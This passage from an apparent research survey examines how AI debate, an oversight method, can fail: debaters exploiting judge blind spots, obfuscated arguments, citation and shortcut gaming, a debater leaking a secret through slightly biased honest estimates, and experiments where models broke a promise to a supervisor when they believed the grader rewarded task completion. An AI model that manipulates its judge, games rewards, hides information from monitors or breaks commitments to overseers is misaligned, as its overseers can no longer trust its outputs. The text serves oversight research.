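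Some string of text might do the same to an AI judge, and some form of manipulation might have nearly the same effect on a person. Kovařík and Carey list this danger among the obstacles to realistic debate. They write that a debater might learn to exploit a "bug" in the human judge, or try bribery or coercion. They distinguish such manipulation from the failures of a judge who is imperfect in predictable ways.

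Debate can survive this kind of attack only if, between equally skilled debaters, gaining control of the judge is harder than breaking the opponent's control. This assumption, which the objection disputes, goes beyond the founding claim about lies. It seems plausible for ordinary persuasion, since a debater can point out that its opponent is flattering the judge. It is much less plausible for a true exploit, which may contain no false statement to refute and may leave the judge unable to weigh the reply. The forged comments in the Gemini training runs were a mild case, and a real critic seems to have been enough to stop them.

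Letting a debater tell the judge to stop reading its opponent doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the rules give a debater that raises this alarm a 25% chance of winning. This discourages false alarms, because only a debater with less than a 25% chance would gain from one. But a debater that can take over the judge now wins 75% of the time just by trying, because its opponent has to raise the alarm. Increasing the chance to 75% would leave the attacker with only 25%, but then any debater with less than a 75% chance would gain from a false alarm. The rules could treat real and false alarms differently only if someone could tell them apart, and the judge can't safely read the evidence.

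### When one answer decides the verdict

Some debate designs reduce the judge's work by basing the verdict on a small part of the argument. In recursive debate, the debaters break a claim into smaller claims, choose one they disagree on, and repeat until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle without reading the rest of the argument.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript that a judge must inspect to decide every case correctly. They calculate that, for all problems that debate can decide efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's size.

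The proof uses a technique called cross-examination. Alice writes out a computation, including the output of every gate in a logical circuit. Bob either accepts it or points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then checks that gate's output against its inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for about a million gates and 33 for about a billion.

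This result saves a lot of human time, but the theorem assumes a judge who always checks the gate correctly. Suppose instead that each step is a question for a human judge, who gets one in a thousand wrong, and that these errors are always on the same questions, scattered at random among the steps. Bob picks which step the judge checks, so the verdict can be much less reliable than the 99.9% we would get by picking the step at random. In a correct argument with 1,000 steps, there is a 63% chance that the judge would wrongly reject at least one of them. With 10,000 steps it is almost certain. If Bob knows which questions the judge gets wrong, he can defeat nearly any long argument, even a sound one.

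Alice can exploit the judge too, by placing a false step where the judge will accept it. An honest Bob will point to that step, and the judge will rule against him. These failures are adversarial in the strict sense, because mistakes on one question in a thousand would do little damage if nobody steered the debate toward them.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata develop this criticism in a 2026 paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, they show that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that what matters is how the judge performs on the worst claims debaters can reach. In the abstract of a talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris describes the same mechanism, with debaters steering arguments toward the judge's cognitive blind spots, and suggests juries as a partial remedy.

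Most experiments on judges don't measure worst-case performance. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so their results describe the judge's average performance. Testing the worst case would mean rewarding debaters for finding claims the judge gets wrong, in a subject where the experimenters know the answers.

### What a safety case has to assume

The problem also affects safety cases for systems trained through debate. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

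Debate is supposed to reach, with far less work, the same answers as an ideal procedure that would explore every possible argument and counterargument and have a judge settle each final question. That is useful only if the ideal procedure gives true answers, which it can't do if its judge is badly wrong.

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to "wash out over the course of training", so their case needs to limit only systematic error. Because a model that imitates human judges would do most of the judging, the case must limit both the human judges' systematic errors about the world and the model's systematic errors in imitating them. The model could even imitate them unfaithfully on purpose, if it schemes with the system it is judging.

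Evidence for these limits would be hard to get. In mathematics, developers could hold trial debates and compare the verdicts with known answers, but accuracy there might not carry over to questions nobody can check. For those questions, developers could look for biases that psychologists have described, but this would miss unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues also say it is unclear how low the error would have to be. They expect good human input to be among the most challenging parts of the whole case, and they don't think current techniques can support a strong version of it.

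A judge can answer every question correctly and still support a false conclusion. A debater might use a word in one sense in one part of the argument and in another sense elsewhere, and if the judge sees only one small claim at a time, each claim looks fine. Buhl and colleagues note that cross-examination prevents this by penalizing inconsistency, but that the debate protocol in their sketch does not prevent it.

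The case allows for some errors. It covers only settings in which serious harm takes many bad actions, and it treats every error as if it had the worst possible effect. With an error rate of 1%, an agent that takes 2,000 actions would take about 20 bad ones, so the argument works only if successful sabotage requires far more than 20. Assuming the worst about each error is sensible because a system that knows what the judge tends to miss can choose where to make its errors.

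One proposed safeguard is much weaker against systematic error than against chance. Before the company used a research paper from the agent, a separately trained version of the model would debate the paper several times, and the paper would have to pass every time. A false paper with an independent one-in-five chance of passing each debate would pass five in a row only about 0.03% of the time. But if it passes because of a blind spot, it will probably pass all five.

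### Planning for errors in unknown places

The safety case relies on a limit on systematic error. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a way to make debate tolerate some systematic error. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Repeating a question helps only with noise, so the procedure has to ask different questions to get around a systematic error.

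The proposed rule lets Bob, the critic, choose a set of questions that makes up no more than the fraction ε and replace the judge's answers to them with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size. An argument that depends on one answer usually fails, because Bob can replace that answer. Alice needs several arguments for her conclusion that don't depend on the same few questions.

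Under the ordinary rules, an honest Bob who knows about a blind spot can only object when he sees the judge accept a false step. The new rule lets him reject the answer outright. But it also makes Alice lose when she is right and has only one way to show it.

Bob can't list every question he would reject because there are too many. The post suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Resetting Cliff after every question keeps his answers consistent, and testing him on a random sample of questions shows whether he rejects too many. But Cliff would have to work out much of his strategy before the debate began, which could be very hard.

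It is also hard to decide which set of questions ε is a fraction of. People might be wrong about very few of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could produce strange questions, most of which people would get wrong. Developers can observe which questions the debaters produce, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

A commenter raised the opposite worry, that the rule might give Bob too much power. Only a tiny share of all questions is relevant to any narrow topic. If Bob can choose his set after hearing the topic, he could replace every relevant answer, and Alice would lose unless she could prove her claim without the judge's help.

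Another comment asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One suggestion in reply was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of the questions and see how often the ordinary judges were wrong. The other was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. This second method would show how much error the developer can guard against while the system still makes progress, which may be less than the error people actually make.

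## Flaws the opponent cannot find or cannot show

A judge with no blind spots will still rule wrongly if the critic never makes the rebuttal that would have changed the verdict. The critic may be sure that an answer is wrong, and be better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, but still be unable to locate the mistake. Or it may locate the mistake but run out of room to explain it.

### One false step among many true ones

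Suppose Alice, the proposer, tells the judge that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and finding them would take far more computation than either debater has available.

Alice splits the possible values of the smaller factor into ten intervals, each equally likely to contain it, and claims of each one that it does not contain the factor. Nine of the ten claims are true. Bob, the critic, knows that one is false but has to guess which, and Alice then splits the interval he picks into ten more. After six rounds, the chance that the debate is still following a false claim is one in a million. The debate would need about 300 rounds to reach single numbers that the judge could check.

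Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, used a similar example in 2020 to explain obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate. They didn't expect this example to cause trouble in practice, because Bob might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than checking his own test. They worried more about debates between people on physics problems, such as how a ball on a string moves. For every problem they studied, they found that a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument that seemed impossible to tell apart from an honest one.

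The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim supports its answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. Eventually it has enough false assumptions to defend a false conclusion, without needing to know which ones are false.

If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who picks steps at random has to check 500 of them for an even chance of finding it. Until the judge finds it, the debate looks just like a debate about a sound argument. Alice says every step is very likely right, Bob says there must be an error somewhere, and each step the judge checks is fine. The judge can't identify the false argument by its length, because honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano mapped two honest arguments and had about 30 claims in each before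 they were halfway through.

This is adversarial Goodhart, because Alice wins by choosing to split her claim in a way that hides the error. A plainer defence of the same answer might have contained a mistake that Bob could point to. Zero-sum rewards don't fix this, because they motivate Bob to find the flaw without making him better able to find it. Doubling his reward would leave his chance in each round at one in ten. The judge can't take Bob's word that the argument contains an error somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

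Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a large argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. That requires the argument to be fairly small, or robust enough that it would take many errors to break it. Researchers have since designed debate protocols for both cases.

### Writing out the whole argument

If the argument is small enough, Alice can write out every step in a form a person could judge, as she did with the circuit in cross-examination, and Bob can point the judge to a false step. If Alice had to write out every step, she couldn't use her trick with the prime number, because she would have to list every possible factor.

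This method is called doubly-efficient debate because both the judge and the honest debater are efficient. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater needs computation proportional to T log T, however much its opponent uses. The number of steps the judge checks doesn't grow with T. With a million steps, the honest debater does roughly 20 million units of work and the judge does a few.

Writing out a whole argument can take a great deal of work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a model defending a large change to a program. The model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Recursive debate requires much less writing. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each rests on 1,000 smaller ones, the full version has a million smaller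 steps, but a recursive debate needs only about 2,000 steps in total, the 1,000 at the top level and the 1,000 beneath the disputed one.

### Making the prover find the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, which keeps the recursive format but changes who has to find the error. Alice is now the prover, and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states how probable he thinks "yes" is.
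2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. Each can depend on the answers to earlier subclaims, so he can express the belief that exactly one of ten is false without knowing which.
4. Bob's new probabilities imply a new probability for the claim that Alice split. If it differs from his earlier one in the direction she predicted, she gains the difference on average and Bob loses it. If it differs in the other direction, she pays him.
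5. Alice picks the subclaim she wants to press, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 90%. Alice says this is too high and splits the claim into three subclaims that must all be true. Bob gives them 80%, 90% and 90%, which together imply about 65%. Alice gains 0.25 times the stake for that round.

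The stakes grow each round, by a factor of 80 for one reasonable choice of settings. An honest Alice may lose a little in early rounds to a Bob who lies consistently, but she wins back more than she lost once he contradicts himself or human judgement. She also receives a small opening reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's first probability favours her answer.

In the prime number debate, Bob can now admit that he doesn't know where the factor is by giving each of the ten intervals a 90% chance of containing no factor. Suppose Alice picks one interval and says that 90% is too low, and human judgement could settle the matter at once. She would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. To gain on average, she would have to know where the factor is, and she doesn't. She also loses most of the opening reward, because Bob ran the quick test and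 gave "prime" a probability near zero.

### What the theorem guarantees

The opening reward is 1/n, where n is the question's length in bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, whatever Bob does, an honest Alice can earn at least (1 − ε)/n on average, where ε is a small tolerance. The proof requires that she can answer every subclaim and that her argument is stable, a condition explained below.

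They also prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that holds her average payoff to about 1/n times the share of questions she answers correctly. For example, if she is right 60% of the time, Bob can hold her payoff to about 0.6/n. So if Alice commits to her best strategy knowing that Bob will adapt to it, she will answer more than a 1 − 4ε fraction of the questions correctly, which is over 96% when ε is 0.01.

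Bob needs more computation than Alice, and the amount he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. Ten subclaims multiply it by about a million, so Alice has to split her claims into very few parts. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the truth, which nobody could do in practice. So the proof shows that a Bob of limited size exists, but training would have to find him.

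### Fragile arguments lose

An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims cause an even smaller error in the probability of its conclusion. Specifically, if each subclaim's probability changes by less than ε, the conclusion's probability must change by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1.

If the probability of each of nine true subclaims is lowered from 100% to 90%, the probability of a conclusion that needs all nine falls to 39%, while that of a conclusion that needs only a majority stays above 99.9%. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = ½, a change of up to 5 percentage points is acceptable, so the second argument passes and the first fails badly. Any argument in which every step has to be right fails this test.

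Without stability, a dishonest Bob could badly misjudge the main claim while giving each subclaim a probability that is only slightly wrong. An honest Alice would gain almost nothing by challenging any of them. So prover-estimator debate stops rewarding obfuscated arguments, but it also stops rewarding some correct arguments that are not stable enough. In training, withholding a reward from a correct argument is usually less harmful than rewarding an obfuscated one.

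A debater can make an argument stable by supporting each step with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that their protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent. If the pieces all share one error, the vote will make a false argument stable, and Alice can win with it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes the stability requirement a rule of the game. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in a few of them, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he can calculate from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

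Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so Bob has about one chance in four of picking one of the 17 at random. If she says that 50 do, an error about a single paper could reverse the conclusion. Bob's chance could then be as low as one in 50, but he can object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

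If Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of success at each of three levels, a single debate exposes a false claim at least one time in 64, and 300 debates expose it 99% of the time. An exhaustive search with 99 subclaims at each level would require about 970,000 final judgements. Li and colleagues also improve on the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, which holds only on average. In their protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both players on each question, whatever the other player does.

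Li and colleagues also prove that if Bob's chance is 1/ρ at each of d levels, where ρ measures sensitivity, any protocol that can only question the human judge needs a number of questions proportional to ρ^d. When all q subclaims must be true, ρ equals q, and no such protocol does much better than searching the whole tree. A protocol can avoid rewarding such an argument, but it can't reliably tell a true one from a false one. They suggest that further progress may require assumptions about how human judgement works, or a better way to use Bob's ability to solve problems.

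### A first attempt at training the game

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. Both players began as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and were then trained separately. They debated whether a proposed answer to a multiple-choice question about a long passage was correct. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge, checking each final subclaim several times and taking a majority vote.

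The estimator learned directly from the judge models' labels, rather than receiving the opposite of the prover's reward as it does in the theory. Its penalty was (y − p)², where p is its probability for a subclaim and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that always assigns 50% gets a penalty of 0.25. The prover trained only on every fifth iteration. Its rewards encouraged it to find the estimator's errors and to split claims in ways that led to correct final answers, and a penalty kept it close to the original model.

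After up to 100 iterations, neither player had learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and the prover hardly changed from the original model, so a frozen copy would probably have done about as well. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a published debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%.

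Guan and Hou argue that the failure comes from a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what ordinary training can learn, and that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their evidence can't settle this, because the models were small, the debates were shallow and the feedback was noisy. They also write in their abstract that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover barely changed, so it can't have learned much.

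The experiment shows that small models can fail to learn the game at all. It didn't measure obfuscation, as the paper acknowledges, so it leaves open whether the protocol resists obfuscated arguments once both sides can play the game. As a next step, the paper suggests training the estimator on clean subclaims until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training a prover against it.

A critic may also fail to expose an error because it has no reason to. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* describes a tiny game in which Alice gives one of two answers and supports it with either a strong or a weak argument. The judge gives the right answer whatever Bob says if Alice uses the strong argument, but repeats what Bob says if she uses the weak one. Alice starts with a random combination of answer and argument and changes it only when she loses.

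Suppose Bob wants to minimize how many debates he loses in the worst case. In that case, Alice is right and uses the strong argument every time, so he loses every debate whatever he does. By that standard, all his strategies are equally good, including always agreeing with her. If he always agrees, then one time in four Alice starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument and stays wrong forever. If Bob instead counts only the losses he could have avoided, he always disagrees, and Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

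A critic trained on its average reward, like the one in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, would gain by disagreeing with a wrong answer, so it should escape this trap as long as it sometimes tries disagreeing.

### True facts and too little time

Sometimes the honest side knows what the judge needs to hear but can't say all of it. Kovařík and Carey study this problem with a model they call feature debate. In this model, the world is a list of facts, and the answer depends on some of them. Both debaters know all the facts. Each states an answer, usually a probability, and then they take turns revealing one fact at a time. The judge updates its belief by the rules of probability and rewards each debater for how close its answer is to the judge's final belief. Debaters can't lie about the facts, because the judge could check any fact they reveal.

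Suppose a bridge passed all ten of its inspections, and two debaters argue before a judge about whether it did. Before the debate, the judge thinks each inspection had an independent 50% chance of a pass. Each debater can reveal three facts. The honest one reveals three passes, while its opponent reveals the bridge's colour, its length and the year it opened. Neither debater has lied, but the judge's probability that the bridge passed all ten has risen only from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 128, when the right answer is 100%.

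Because the judge rewards answers close to its final belief, both debaters do best by answering "1 in 128" from the start. Training would therefore teach even the honest debater to give an answer it knows is wrong.

The judge in this model overlooks what the opponent's silence implies. If the bridge had failed an inspection, the opponent would have said so, so its talk about colour and length is strong evidence that there was no failure. A judge who reasoned this way would get the right answer. But silence is evidence only if the opponent could have found the failure. In the prime number debate, Bob can't name a factor even though one exists, so a judge who took his silence as proof would be wrong.

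Kovařík and Carey prove that feature debate gives the right answer if each debater can reveal at least as many facts as the question depends on. If the debaters are one fact short, the error can be as large as possible in the worst case, and for some questions it is also large on average. If the question is whether an odd number of inspections passed, the judge stays at 50% until it has seen every result.

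A debater can also waste its opponent's turns. It might reveal that the steel came from a faulty batch, which makes the bridge look unsafe. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal that later tests cleared the steel. If the rebuttal takes several facts, one misleading fact can use up several turns.

Short debates work better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence that the judge can add up, because each side presents its strongest evidence first. They can still favor the wrong side if the honest side has many weak points and its opponent has one strong one. Suppose the honest side has five pieces of evidence worth 1 each and its opponent has one worth 2. The opponent leads after one turn each, the sides are level after two, and the honest side leads after three.

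Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by switching the speaking order. If this changes the debaters' rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. But a debate can pass this test and still mislead the judge. In the bridge example, the order makes no difference, yet the judge ends up almost certain of the wrong answer.

### When a few checks are worse than none

If the debaters can't show the judge everything, the judge could look some of it up. One experiment tested this with three invented continents, each with a page of history and politics. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read one of these pages and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge, either the same model or an 8-billion-parameter one, saw only the debate. It could then ask another model, which had the page, a limited number of yes-or-no questions about the debaters' statements.

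| Questions allowed | Dishonest side won, 70B judge | Dishonest side won, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Each figure comes from the same 318 debates, so the change must come from the checks and chance variation in the judge's answers. The larger judge made no mistakes when it could ask 20 questions, but that test covered only 39 debates. A judge with a true error rate of 5.3% would make no mistakes in 39 debates about one time in eight.

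The experimenter read the debates that the judges got right without checks but wrong with them, and found two main causes. The first caused about 60% of the larger judge's new errors. This judge often checked a roughly true statement by the honest debater and got the answer "no". In one case, it asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment but didn't mention whether there had been a dispute. The judge got "no" when the answer should have been "not addressed", and it lost confidence in the honest side.

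The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. When the answer came back "yes", it decided the dishonest side had the better case. This accounted for about 80% of its new errors. The experimenter thinks the first problem may come mostly from the experiment's design, and that stronger models should be less prone to the second, though people make both mistakes too.

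The judge asked its questions after the debate had ended, so neither side could respond to the answers. The honest debater had read the page and could have explained in one sentence that the penalty was paid and that the "no" concerned only the words "without dispute". Letting both sides comment on each check before the verdict would test whether the harm comes from the checks themselves or from the lack of a reply.

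## Features that accompany good answers without causing them

A judge who can't check an answer directly can still look for signs that its author understood the question. Worked steps, citations and a confident conclusion are more common in good answers than in bad ones. They don't make an answer right, though, so training a model to produce them for their own sake is causal Goodhart.

### Where the signs get their value

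Understanding a question makes an answer more likely to be right and more likely to have the features usually found in good answers. Those features then influence the judge's verdict. They don't make the answer right, so they are evidence of correctness only as long as understanding produces them.

A hypothetical model understands half of the questions it receives. When it understands a question, it answers correctly 90% of the time and cites a source 80% of the time. When it doesn't, these figures are 30% and 20%. Within each group of questions, correctness and citation are unrelated.

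| Model | Answers with a citation | Right, if cited | Right, if not cited | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 78% | 42% | 60% |
| Trained to cite, with no more understanding | 100% | 60% | none left | 60% |
| Trained until it understands every question | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Before training, a judge who favours cited answers does well. In the second row, the model has learned to attach a citation to everything, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, and the judge can no longer learn anything from a citation. In the third row, which is the outcome the developer hopes for, training has improved the model's understanding, the shared cause, and accuracy has risen to 90%. But even here, selecting further for citations would be useless, because the remaining errors have nothing to do with understanding and citations no longer separate right answers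 from wrong ones.

The remaining subtype involves a step between the goal and the measure. If a solution to an equation is right, substituting it back works, and the model can report this to the judge. If the model learns to write "substituting back confirms this" after every solution, the report no longer depends on whether the solution is right.

If a developer selected only the cited answers from the untrained model, 78% of them would be right. Reinforcement learning begins similarly, by rewarding cited answers because they are more often right. It then changes the model to write more of them, and learning to add citations is usually easier than learning to understand more questions. This is another example of the cobra effect, so the failure is often both causal and adversarial.

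### Signs that a critic can check

A proposer who cites a source claims that it supports a statement, and the critic can read the source and report that it doesn't. If the only citations that hold up are the ones the model would have written before training, a judge who ignores the others is back in the situation in the first row of the table, and the proposer gains nothing from citing sources that don't support its statements. The critic can also redo a calculation to show that it doesn't hold up.

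Some experiments have built part of this check into the rules. Julian Michael's *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes debates about short stories in which the debaters could use certified quotations, so the judge had some text to rely on. Certifying a quotation doesn't show that the passage means what the debater says it means, so the opponent still has to check the interpretation.

The proposer can respond by searching for a source that actually supports a wrong claim. Such sources are rare on many questions, so a citation that survives the critic's check is still some evidence that the answer is right. It is very weak evidence when hundreds of web pages repeat the same mistake.

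Confidence is harder to check because a confident tone contains no claim that the critic can look up. The critic can show that the confidence is misplaced only by showing that the answer is wrong, and a judge who accepts that no longer needs the tone as evidence of whether the answer is right.

A critic cannot neutralize a feature that the judge's own rule rewards. Suppose the rule gives an answer seven points for being correct and three for citing sources. If the critic shows that none of the sources is relevant, the judge will agree but still award the three points, because the rule requires only that the answer cite sources. Unlike a blind spot, this is not a mistake by the judge, and a more capable judge would only apply the rule more faithfully. The critic soon learns to criticize something else. The developer has to fix the rule, for instance by giving points only for sources that support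 the claims.

### Right answers by the wrong route

A rule can also leave out something the developer wants. In the Gemini training runs that Kenton and colleagues reported in 2026, the judge ruled only on whether the final answer was correct. A critic that finds an invalid step behind a correct answer can then gain from pointing it out only if this makes the judge doubt the answer. A good judge will still rule the answer correct, so the critic loses even though its objection is true. The critic would also gain nothing by warning that a correct answer has harmful side effects, or that the user has asked the wrong question.

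Right answers with unsound reasoning are common. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for solutions that skipped the step a problem was designed to test and used a shortcut instead, such as a numerical search, a half-remembered formula adjusted to fit, or a guess checked against a few of the conditions. The same technique can be legitimate elsewhere. Trying candidate roots is fine if the search covers every possibility, but stopping at the first one that fits is a shortcut unless something rules out the rest.

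A panel of AI judges found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Among answers counted as correct on hard problems, the share reached by a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

Whether solutions that use shortcuts are less accurate depends on the model. The published figures imply that GPT-4.1 was right in about 7% of the solutions where it used a shortcut and 14% of those where it didn't. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 43% and 42%. For a model like Opus 4.7, a reward based on final answers would not favor derivations, and it might favor shortcuts, since models probably take them more often on the problems they find hardest.

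The form of the answer may also affect how often solutions take shortcuts. Shortcuts appeared in 16% of solutions on a physics benchmark and 42% of solutions to the mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers are easier to guess and check than formulas, though they don't treat this as established. If they are right, competition mathematics, where many answers are whole numbers, is a poor test of whether debate training teaches sound reasoning.

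Whether a shortcut is a problem depends on what the developer wants, as one of Ren and colleagues' examples shows. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, tested odd numbers near it and multiplied primes together until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory that the problem was supposed to test. But every whole number has only one factorization into primes, so the match proves the answer. That is enough for a developer who wanted only the factors. If the developer wanted to teach the model number theory, a verdict on the final answer would be the same but would reward something else.

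Betting on a guess is a worse shortcut. One model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing a candidate and checking it. If training rewards bets that happen to succeed, the model may also make such bets when nobody can tell whether they succeeded.

### True claims that serve a second aim

A debater with an aim besides winning can pursue it by choosing among arguments that support the same verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A proposer who also wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance can prove the bridge unsafe with evidence that mostly points to maintenance. Every statement is true and the verdict is right, so the critic has nothing false to attack.

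In their formal model, a debater has a task objective Φ, such as winning, and a latent objective Ψ, which covers any other effect it wants the exchange to have. It chooses a strategy that maximizes the expected value of

Φ + λΨ

where λ is the weight it gives to the second aim. It considers only strategies whose expected Φ is at least some threshold γ, so that it still performs the task acceptably. If a single strategy could win, the debater would have no freedom to pursue Ψ. Usually many strategies can.

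Holland and colleagues work out how much freedom remains in a version of cross-examination for computations that involve chance. In each of T rounds, Alice states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1, and a random draw then fixes the bit. Bob may stop the debate and challenge her figure, and the judge then checks it by sampling. Alice also knows a two-valued secret that is irrelevant to the question. If the secret has one value, she adds a small amount Δ to every honest estimate, and if it has the other, she subtracts Δ.

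How large Δ can be depends on how sensitive the final result is to small errors in the steps. Holland and colleagues call this sensitivity K and set d to 150K, rounded up. If Δ is below 1/(16d), an honest Bob almost never has grounds for a challenge, and Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the true probability that the computation accepts. The record of the debate still reveals information about her secret, and the amount grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the secret is fully revealed. Δ is squared for the same reason that it takes about 1/Δ² tosses to detect that a coin is off balance by Δ. A larger Δ reveals the secret in fewer rounds, but if Δ is well above Bob's tolerance of 1/(2d), he catches Alice and she loses.

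With K = 1, Alice has to keep Δ below 1/2,400. Revealing most of the secret would then take about 2,400² rounds, or nearly six million, up to a constant factor that the theorem leaves open. Cross-examination is meant for computations of that length, but the debates in training experiments have lasted only a few turns. However, a debater writing ordinary prose can do much more than nudge a probability, because it can choose which true facts to mention. The theorem shows that a debater can win honestly while serving a second aim, but its numbers are of little use for estimating how much a debater could convey in prose.

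As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W rounds as well as a single estimate. Random errors mostly cancel in the average, but a consistent bias doesn't. They prove that an unbiased Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice with a bias of 1/(d√W) or more wins at most one time in 150. With K = 1 and a window of 10,000 rounds, this lowers the bias she can get away with from about 1/2,400 to below 1/15,000, and she would need roughly 39 times as many rounds to reveal as much. It also makes more work for the judge, who has to check the whole window.

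The check detects only a lean in one direction. If Alice leaned one way in odd rounds and the other way in even rounds, her average error would stay near zero, and a reader who knew the pattern could still recover the secret. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied.

The model assumes that a debater already has a second aim besides winning. Rewarding wins gives the debater no reason to acquire or drop such an aim.

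### When approval becomes the aim

Training could give a model an aim its developer didn't intend. In one experiment, an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right. As long as the coin stayed there, nobody could have distinguished this agent from one that was aiming for the coin. A model trained on a grader's scores may likewise learn to aim for high scores instead of the quality they are supposed to measure.

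Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether models follow their graders by changing what the models believed about them. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the company's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly likes, the model is following the grader. The documents must set two authorities against each other, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that everyone else likes it too.

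They applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on coding style grew during the run, while the balance between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also tests honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The paper reports how often the model broke the promise.

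| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

By the end of the run, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward. The evidence that this dependence increased comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also found the increase weaker and less certain on two of their four main coding tests.

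They did not test debate, which could either weaken or strengthen the incentive to learn the judge's tastes. A critic might weaken it by making the reward depend on more than those tastes. But debate also rewards both players for working out what persuades the judge. Within a single debate, a critic can do little about a proposer whose only goal is to win. While the judge is rewarding right answers, such a proposer may write exactly what an honest one would, leaving the critic no flaw to point out. Applying the same method to two proposers, one trained with a critic and one without, would show which sides with the judge more often when the judge and the developer disagree.

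### Asking a wider question

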